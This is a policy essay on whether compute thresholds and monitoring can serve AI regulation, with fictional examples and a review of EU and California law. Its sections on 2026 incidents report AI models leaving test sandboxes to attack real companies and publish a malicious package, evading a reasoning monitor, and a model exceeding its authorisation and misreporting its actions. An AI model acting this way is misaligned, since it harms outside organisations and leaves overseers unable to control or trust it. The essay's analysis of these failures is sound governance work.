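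Anthropic offers its most powerful model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which "are the same underlying model" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, this is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

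The difference matters because the safeguards determine who can get the model's help with making weapons. Anthropic released the previous version in the same two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for that version judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

A perfect compute monitor would show the same training compute for Fable and Mythos, because there was only one model to train. Their prices are also the same, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or part of a word). Inference records might reveal slightly more, because different models do different amounts of arithmetic per token. An exact count could therefore show that another model had answered some of Fable's requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the original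 Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A regulator that saw a similar rate could guess that the safeguards were on, but safeguards that obstructed vaccine researchers and let would-be poisoners through could produce the same rate.

None of this is a serious problem for compute monitoring as a trigger, because the monitor would find the training run and the examiners could then ask about both products. A rule based on training compute alone would have to permit or forbid both.

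### Tests that reached the real internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

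The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had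 missed.

These incidents used very little compute. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Even if every run had occupied an eight-chip server for 34 hours, together they would have used about 1,900 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, which could supply that much compute in about six seconds. A perfect monitor would have correctly classified the seven runs as inference, the same classification it would have given an enormous number of harmless jobs.

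Network records might have been more useful than compute records, but only to someone who knew that the test machines were supposed to be offline. Those machines don't need to contain AI chips, since the model can run elsewhere and send them commands. Some tests also deliberately give the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests of this kind.

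Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts of what its models had written and done, and its first assessment of them was too generous. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their developers intend. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

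The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its newer models from "very low" to "low" in its September system card. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures, and the amount of compute was not a factor.

A regulator judging how well Anthropic handled the incidents would look mainly at dates. The company began its review on July 23, found the first three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27, but the earliest incident had gone undetected for about seven months. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff.

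The case also poses a problem for people who favour examining developers. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted limits. One of its newer types of automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Larkfield could run every test on a regulator's list, prove through confidential computing that it had done so, and still miss a fault like this. Examiners with the transcripts would at least have a chance of finding it later.

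### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported the actions it had taken, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

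A perfect compute monitor would have shown OpenAI training a model and then running smaller jobs, some of which were evaluations, but it could not have shown the evaluation scores. By October, a regulator might have concluded from the pattern of inference that OpenAI had not deployed a new model, but this information was also available on OpenAI's website.

A regulator could not have told from training compute that GPT-6.1 Astra was the model to hold back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the safety failings. If a regulator counts only the main training run, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the shelved model and its repaired successor will have the same training compute. If it also counts later training, as the EU's recital suggests, the totals may differ, but the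 regulator could not tell from the difference which model was more deceptive. A cap low enough to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would probably also stop the repaired version.

An earlier decision at OpenAI would have shown up more clearly in compute records. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards before going ahead. Compute monitoring might have shown that chips were idle or had moved to other work. But a power failure or a change in business plans could have the same effect, so the regulator would have had to ask OpenAI for the reason.

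In both cases OpenAI itself decided to stop. Jackson thinks the company was right about GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that the choice belonged to a private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model. OpenAI's procedures for such decisions also cover more than compute. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses the compute thresholds in the law, but its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A regulator that wanted to know whether anyone could overrule the chief executive on a release would have to read such documents and then find out whether the company follows them.

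### What compute records reveal about honesty

Supporters of compute monitoring have a good argument that compute records can help a regulator judge a developer's safety claims, even though the records don't measure safety directly. A provider's records can expose a developer that understates a training run or fails to report one. If a developer lies about its largest project, the regulator has reason to doubt its safety claims too.

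Internal use may be where this helps most, because outsiders have few other ways to notice it. Suppose Larkfield tells the regulator that a few dozen employees are trying out an unreleased model. Northgate's records show 20,000 chips running inference around the clock, with almost no traffic to the outside. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 10% of that speed, since inference often uses chips less fully than training does. Together they perform

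20,000 × 10^15 × 0.10 = 2 × 10^18 operations a second.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token. If Larkfield's model uses a trillion parameters for each token, the chips can produce

2 × 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 1 million tokens a second.

If each copy of the model runs at 50 tokens a second, one million tokens a second means 20,000 copies are working at once. A few dozen people trying out a model could hardly account for that many. Larkfield would have to explain whether the copies were writing its software, running experiments or trading shares.

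The record may have an innocent explanation. Developers also use models to generate artificial training data, and reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, so preparing the next model could produce the same record. The regulator also needs a rule that requires Larkfield to report internal use. *Beyond Training* notes that the EU's AI Act applies to models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has yet worked out what this requires for inference.

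Checks on scale would have added little in the 2026 cases. Anthropic said openly that Fable and Mythos were one model and published its own account of the test incidents, and OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has accused either company of misstating its compute in these episodes. Jackson does criticise OpenAI's candour, because the company seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. But OpenAI could have reported its compute accurately and still delayed telling them.

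A developer that knows which of its statements the regulator can check will take the most care over those. A match between Northgate's records and Larkfield's figures is therefore only weak evidence that Larkfield is honest in general. A mismatch is much more informative, and sending in examiners is the sensible response.

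## When a compute threshold selects the wrong developers

A regulator that relies on a compute threshold will make two kinds of mistake. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the regulator will examine a developer that trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and overlook one that trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25. How often this happens depends on how closely models' capabilities track their training compute, and that relationship has weakened since the US government adopted its threshold in 2023.

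### The case for a compute filter

Heim and Koessler base their defence of thresholds on three correlations. More training compute usually lowers a model's error on its training task. Lower error usually brings greater capabilities. Greater capabilities usually bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model in more harmful ways and will rely on it more. None of these correlations is tight, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it to the alternatives for deciding which models to look at first, mostly for practical reasons.

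Compute is easy to measure, since a developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data. Large training runs are expensive enough that developers plan them carefully, so a regulator can get an estimate before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A compute threshold is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse model, whereas it could make a model do badly on a particular test and lose very little. Finally, compute rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25.

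Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk thoroughly only if it does.

Heim and Koessler propose that a developer that crosses the threshold should notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, and that the results, rather than the threshold, should determine which safeguards it must adopt. Their principle is that a crude measure should lead to requirements that are provisional and cheap to meet, while expensive or final ones need a more accurate measure. They allow a few precautions before the results are in, such as strong security around a large training run, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They relax the principle somewhat for thresholds so high that only a handful of rich companies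 cross them. The principle still counts against using compute monitoring as a replacement for oversight, because a ban on large training runs would attach the most drastic requirement to one of the crudest measures.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

The July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Both defenders and critics of thresholds still cite it. Sara Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers.

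Hooker's main evidence was that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, the best average score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. She credited better data and training methods, which add little or nothing to the count of operations. She also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

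The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker thought it covered some models unnecessarily and could be evaded. One model exceeded it sixfold but seemed no more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid it by limiting biological sequences to just under half of the training data.

She proposed ranking models each year on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that governments worry about, and giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10%. The threshold would change as models change, much as the EU's threshold for risk of poverty changes with the median income.

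Her comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they look. She measures size in parameters rather than operations, and a small model trained on enough data can use a lot of compute. She also often compares newer models with older ones, and none of the models she names was the most capable of its day.

Heim and Koessler replied that the essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, since a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely if proper tests follow. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay on the AI news site Transformer, added that without a threshold every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Hooker's index has the same difficulty, because nobody can rank models by performance without testing them all. But the Transformer essay also relied on the claim that the leading language models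 had always been the ones trained with the most compute, which was no longer true within a year.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Heim and Koessler had expected that techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would, but they thought these techniques were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could set thresholds with a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

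Reasoning models used up a margin of about that size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut the compute for the main training run about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on later training can cut its spending on the main run from $200 million to $20 million and get an equally good model. Epoch AI thinks this is how GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search with less training compute. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A regulator ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5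 was the better model.

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning after the main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that for a version of o1, this stage took less than 10% of the compute used in GPT-4o's main training run. The compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. A regulator could add this compute to the total, but the total would still be misleading, because each operation spent on reinforcement learning has improved models much more than one spent on the main run.

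This source of error may not keep growing. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that developers could keep multiplying the compute they use for reinforcement learning for little more than another year, because by then it would be a large share of all training compute. After that, better models would again need much more total compute. If so, reasoning models lowered the compute needed for a given capability once, by a factor of about ten, and a regulator could correct for that by moving the threshold once.

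Inference is harder to correct for. A user can get better answers from a reasoning model by letting it work for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which every tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 10^0.7, or about five times, as much training compute. Take a model trained with 10^24 operations and give it 10,000 times the usual inference. It should then perform like a model trained with

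10^24 × 10^(4 × 0.7) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is well above the US threshold, though the model itself used only a hundredth of it.

Ord adds that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. They work best on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Few people could afford ten thousand times the inference for everyday use, but someone trying to break into a power company needs it for only one task.

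*Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on inference compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that such a threshold would be difficult to add because researchers understand much less about how performance grows with inference than with training, several people may run the same agent without knowing of one another, and an agent can look up results that somebody else used a great deal of compute to produce. Ord objects that current thresholds classify models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer uses a model. He considers a rule that would cover models above 10^26 operations and also those above about 10^24 that developers have trained to use long inference. Since nearly all the leading developers now train their models this way, the rule would in practice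 lower their threshold to 10^24.

### Tools and software around the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements in capability that don't come from a better underlying model. They describe gains from extra inference, from the software around a model, and from restricted data or equipment.

Software of this kind, often called a scaffold, gives the model tools, splits up its work and feeds results back to it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues cite an example of misuse from autumn 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Specialised data can matter even more. Goemans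 and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

Someone who builds a powerful scaffold may never have trained a model, so records of training compute would not lead a regulator to them. A threshold might still lead to the developer of the underlying model, who can watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls work less well if the developer has published the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model on their own chips. Scaffolds also spread easily because they are only text and code. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

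Goemans and colleagues mainly criticize the tests developers run before release, not compute thresholds. A developer can't try every tool and scaffold its customers will invent, so a test may understate what the model will eventually do. A regulator that replaced its compute threshold with a capability test would therefore still miss some of the capabilities that these tools and scaffolds add. Goemans and colleagues recommend keeping oversight of models and adding oversight of companies, cloud services and the systems people build with models.

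### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for the main training run. Suppose it now takes 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that the requirement falls to a third each year. After two years, the same capability needs

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Larkfield AI, the invented developer from earlier sections, could then train the model in 29 days on about 11,000 chips instead of 100,000. By Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, the rental bill would fall from $70 million to about $8 million even if chips became no cheaper, while the threshold would stay at 10^26.

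The rate of 3 is an assumption, on the cautious side of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, but from the prices of running models, not the compute needed to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' capabilities on a common scale, has a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. In February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on several such estimates, put his best guess at 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. The highest figure here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

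| Source of the rate | Yearly reduction | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Assumption in the example | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |

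The estimates differ so much because researchers know the training compute of only a few models, and because benchmarks go out of date quickly. Ho also warns that developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

The benefit of better methods may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study, compares old and new training methods in small experiments. It found that at 10^16 operations, a decade of new methods might have made training only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. Most of the gain at larger scales came from a single change, the switch to the type of neural network that language models now use. This makes it less likely that very small companies will suddenly match the leaders, though the experiments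 used many orders of magnitude less compute than current models. But Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models, and that helps companies that are behind.

MIRI's figure is an outlier, but it matters because it tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. A regulator worried about dangerous models below its threshold needs to know about that model rather than the average one. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halves each year, a threshold set to match that capability is four times too high after two years.

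Lowering the threshold would capture more developers, but the number of models above it is already growing. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also forecasts how many models fixed thresholds will capture. Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would keep the number manageable, but more models with dangerous capabilities would fall below it.

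Some developers use effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations to account for more efficient methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and an outsider might need to know the secrets behind a developer's efficient methods to check it.

### What counts as training compute

Two people could honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold because they count different parts of its development. Suppose Larkfield uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to have another model write some of the training data. If the regulator counts only the main run, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the total is 8 × 10^25. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. Also adding the operations used to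 write training data, which a recital of the EU's AI Act would include, brings the total to 1.15 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list more cases that a law would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a developer may do some of the work twice. An experimental technique may use a lot of compute and improve nothing. If models learn continuously while customers use them, all their inference might count as training. If a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, the law would have to specify whether it also covers a new model that uses this design but takes far less compute. Hooker adds the cases of models made of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one question, and of separately trained models that developers combine afterwards.

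Heim and Koessler reply that such details rarely matter, because training compute grows so fast that most models soon end up far from any given threshold. They also considered later training too small to count, since it usually used around 1% as much compute as the main run. That second reason has weakened, because by mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training made up 10 to 20% of total training compute, and observers expected the share to rise.

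Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can reduce training compute by far more than a few per cent. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If Larkfield distils its own large model, the regulator will already have found it through the large one. But if Larkfield distils a competitor's model by collecting the model's answers, Northgate's records will show only a small training run.

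Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to count compute in whichever way keeps them below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training practices to check the count, which would take a lot of staff time without making anyone safer.

### Selecting companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the counting problem by selecting companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could count spending on compute alone. Cloud firms' invoices would then help check what developers report.

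Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. US law regulates many financial firms as whole companies because their products change constantly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating each product makes more sense for drugs, which change little after they leave the factory. With an entity-based trigger, the regulator also doesn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Legislators can follow a list of large companies more easily than changes in training methods, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at only five to ten.

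OpenAI's record supports the idea of a spending trigger. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, when it released GPT-5, a flagship model trained with less compute than the one before. A spending trigger would have covered OpenAI throughout, no matter how GPT-5's operations were counted. Outsiders can also estimate spending for companies that publish accounts, as Epoch AI has done for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

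A law could also combine spending with compute. One hybrid covers all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, or spent at least $100 million on the compute for one. Another adds a test of annual spending, and its coverage depends heavily on whether a company must meet one test or both. Suppose the annual spending trigger is $1 billion, and Larkfield spends $300 million in a year when it trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The law would cover Larkfield if one test is enough, but not if both are required. At 2024 prices, a company could rent the chips for about fourteen runs of 10^26 operations with $1 billion, so a spending trigger that high would miss some developers that a compute threshold finds.

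Companies might try to evade a spending trigger by dividing their research among subsidiaries that each stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion. Banking rules include a test for whether companies are under common control, and labour law has one for whether several firms are really a single enterprise. So few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be conspicuous. This answer is convincing for companies like OpenAI and Google, which couldn't hide that their units work together.

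Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous models that come from smaller companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If one of those capabilities is help with biological weapons, a rule for billion-dollar companies will soon cover only some of the sources of that help. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose risks of their own and need oversight. They say a second set of rules could cover smaller companies as long as there are few of them. Beyond that, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the general question of how to regulate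 models behind the frontier.

### Selecting models by what they can do

A law could directly name the dangerous capabilities that regulators care about. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this possibility in 2024 when he questioned whether an AI safety bill should depend on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks. The EU's AI Act already defines its strictest category by "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding its compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

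Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are more closely related to risk than compute is, but think capabilities make a poor first filter. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose.

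Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous abilities could discourage developers from testing for them. Suppose Larkfield's researchers suspect that their new model could help someone make a pathogen. If the law applies only to models with that ability, a thorough test can only add to Larkfield's duties, so the company is better off not running one. The public would then learn less about these risks, because it still depends on developers for most of what it knows about them. Under a spending or compute trigger, the law covers Larkfield whatever the test finds, so the company has less reason to avoid testing.

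The incentive would be weaker if the regulator or an independent laboratory ran the tests. But they couldn't test every model in depth, so they would need a filter like compute or spending to choose which to test first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it might be reasonable to cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would be most useful as a second way to trigger an examination, when outside researchers find something alarming in a model below the other thresholds.

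### What happens to a developer the threshold misses

Suppose two years have passed and Larkfield has trained its pathogen model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. If compute monitoring is a trigger, Northgate does not warn the regulator. But an employee might report the danger, outside researchers might test the model after its release, or Larkfield's spending might bring it under another rule. The regulator could then send in examiners, because it already has them. If the law lets the regulator approach only companies above the threshold, Larkfield goes unexamined.

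If compute monitoring replaces oversight of developers, Larkfield may release the model because it is within the limit. No rule requires the company to test the model, and no examiners are available to follow up the employee's report.

Wrongly flagging a harmless model also does more harm when a compute cap replaces oversight, because the cap forbids anyone to train the model, while a trigger only leads to an unnecessary examination. A regulator can therefore set a trigger low, with a tenfold safety margin, and accept the extra staff time. The same margin on a cap would forbid many useful models, so the regulator would face pressure to set the cap high, which would allow more models that are dangerous.

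Examinations also help a regulator notice that its threshold is out of date. If examiners find that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can do what required 10^26 a year earlier, they can recommend a lower threshold. A regulator that only counted operations would have no test results of its own and might learn of the change only after an accident.

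## What crossing a threshold requires under current laws

Legislators have so far used compute as a trigger for oversight. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute, and none of them forbids a training run, whatever its size. The requirements range from a short web page to tests by the regulator's own experts.

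The model from the counting example in the previous section shows the differences. Larkfield AI used a total of 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10^25 to generate training data. Suppose Larkfield is based in San Francisco, had revenue of $300 million in 2026, and releases the model in early 2027 to customers in the EU, New York and Illinois.

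### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total.

Larkfield passes that point very early. If it trains on 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, it reaches the threshold after

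10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the two weeks will often start before the training does. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 expect developers to estimate their compute before the main run. A developer can base the estimate on the chips it uses or on the model's design, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%.

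Larkfield can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that the training run went badly and the model performs far below the leading ones. Larkfield bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. Suppose Larkfield distils its large model into a small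 one using only 6 × 10^24 operations, and 12,000 businesses in the EU sign up for it. The Commission would then have a reason to designate the small model, and Larkfield could ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

These two procedures address much of Hooker's criticism of thresholds. The first can exempt a harmless model above the threshold, and the second lets the regulator apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. The second works only if someone notices the model, and compute records would not help with that.

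Once its model is in the category, Larkfield must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Every developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk, must keep technical documentation that states how much compute training took, and give it to the AI Office on request.

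These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them.

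### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

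The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data, so Larkfield's model comes to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise that SB 53 doesn't apply. California has no procedure like the European one for designating a model below the threshold, so their advice would be the same however dangerous the model turned out to be.

Suppose that in mid-2027 Larkfield improves the model with another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes Larkfield a frontier developer. When it releases the improved model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns safety testing.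 Larkfield must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report such a risk.

The fuller duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. It must then publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models it uses internally. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its risk assessments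 and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

Larkfield decides what its framework contains, but it must follow the framework once it has published it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That provision applies only to large frontier developers, so while Larkfield's revenue is below $500 million, it must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under that provision if it doesn't.

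The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests would probably not have counted, because they were far smaller in scale and Anthropic attributed them to recklessness rather than attempts to deceive the company.

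Even when a developer has to report an incident, the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Transcripts were essential to Anthropic's review of its test incidents, and a developer that had deleted its transcripts could have reported little more than the date and a short description.

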